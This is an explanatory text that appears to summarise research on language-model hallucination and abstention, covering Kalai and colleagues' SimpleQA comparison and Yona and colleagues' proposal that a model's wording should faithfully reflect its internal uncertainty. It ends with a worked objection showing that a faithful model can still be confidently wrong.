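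Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and the results suggest that declining more questions does not always mean losing so many right answers. If o4-mini had declined as many questions as GPT-5-thinking-mini, choosing them at random, its right answers would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, still got 22% right. The models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that awareness of limits can improve too.

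Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its internal uncertainty, rather than have the model either answer plainly or not answer. They call this faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might give a conflicting one. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, declining to give any of them would withhold the 60% that are right. The model could instead give them all as tentative answers.

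Yona and colleagues consider it easier to make a model's words match its internal state than to remove every error, because the developer has access to both the words and the state. Information about that state would also help a model with a search engine decide when to search and how far to trust a result that conflicts with what it has stored.

Imitation alone is unlikely to teach a model to draw on knowledge of itself when it reports its limits, because fixed examples of hedging go out of date. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. They recommend tests that alter the model's internal state, as Lindsey did, or compare the model with others.

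The strongest objection to their proposal is that a faithful model can be confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 80 of 100 questions, is right on 60 of those, and varies its answers to the other 20. It should sound sure on 80 questions, and it will be wrong on 20 of them. If further training makes it repeat a single wrong answer to 15 of the questions on which it used to vary, it should sound sure on 95 and will be wrong on 35 of them. Its wording is as faithful as before, but a user who relies on it is worse off.

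This could happen in practice, since preference training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer. Yona and colleagues list preserving a base model's uncertainty during later training as an unsolved problem. They call the remaining confident errors honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can correct. Others hope that better methods will find a signal of truth inside models that goes beyond their confidence. Yona and colleagues doubt that one exists for the full range of obscure facts, because classifiers trained to detect truth often fail on new kinds of question. Until someone finds such a signal, a developer who trains for faithful wording also has to check the model's confident answers against the facts.
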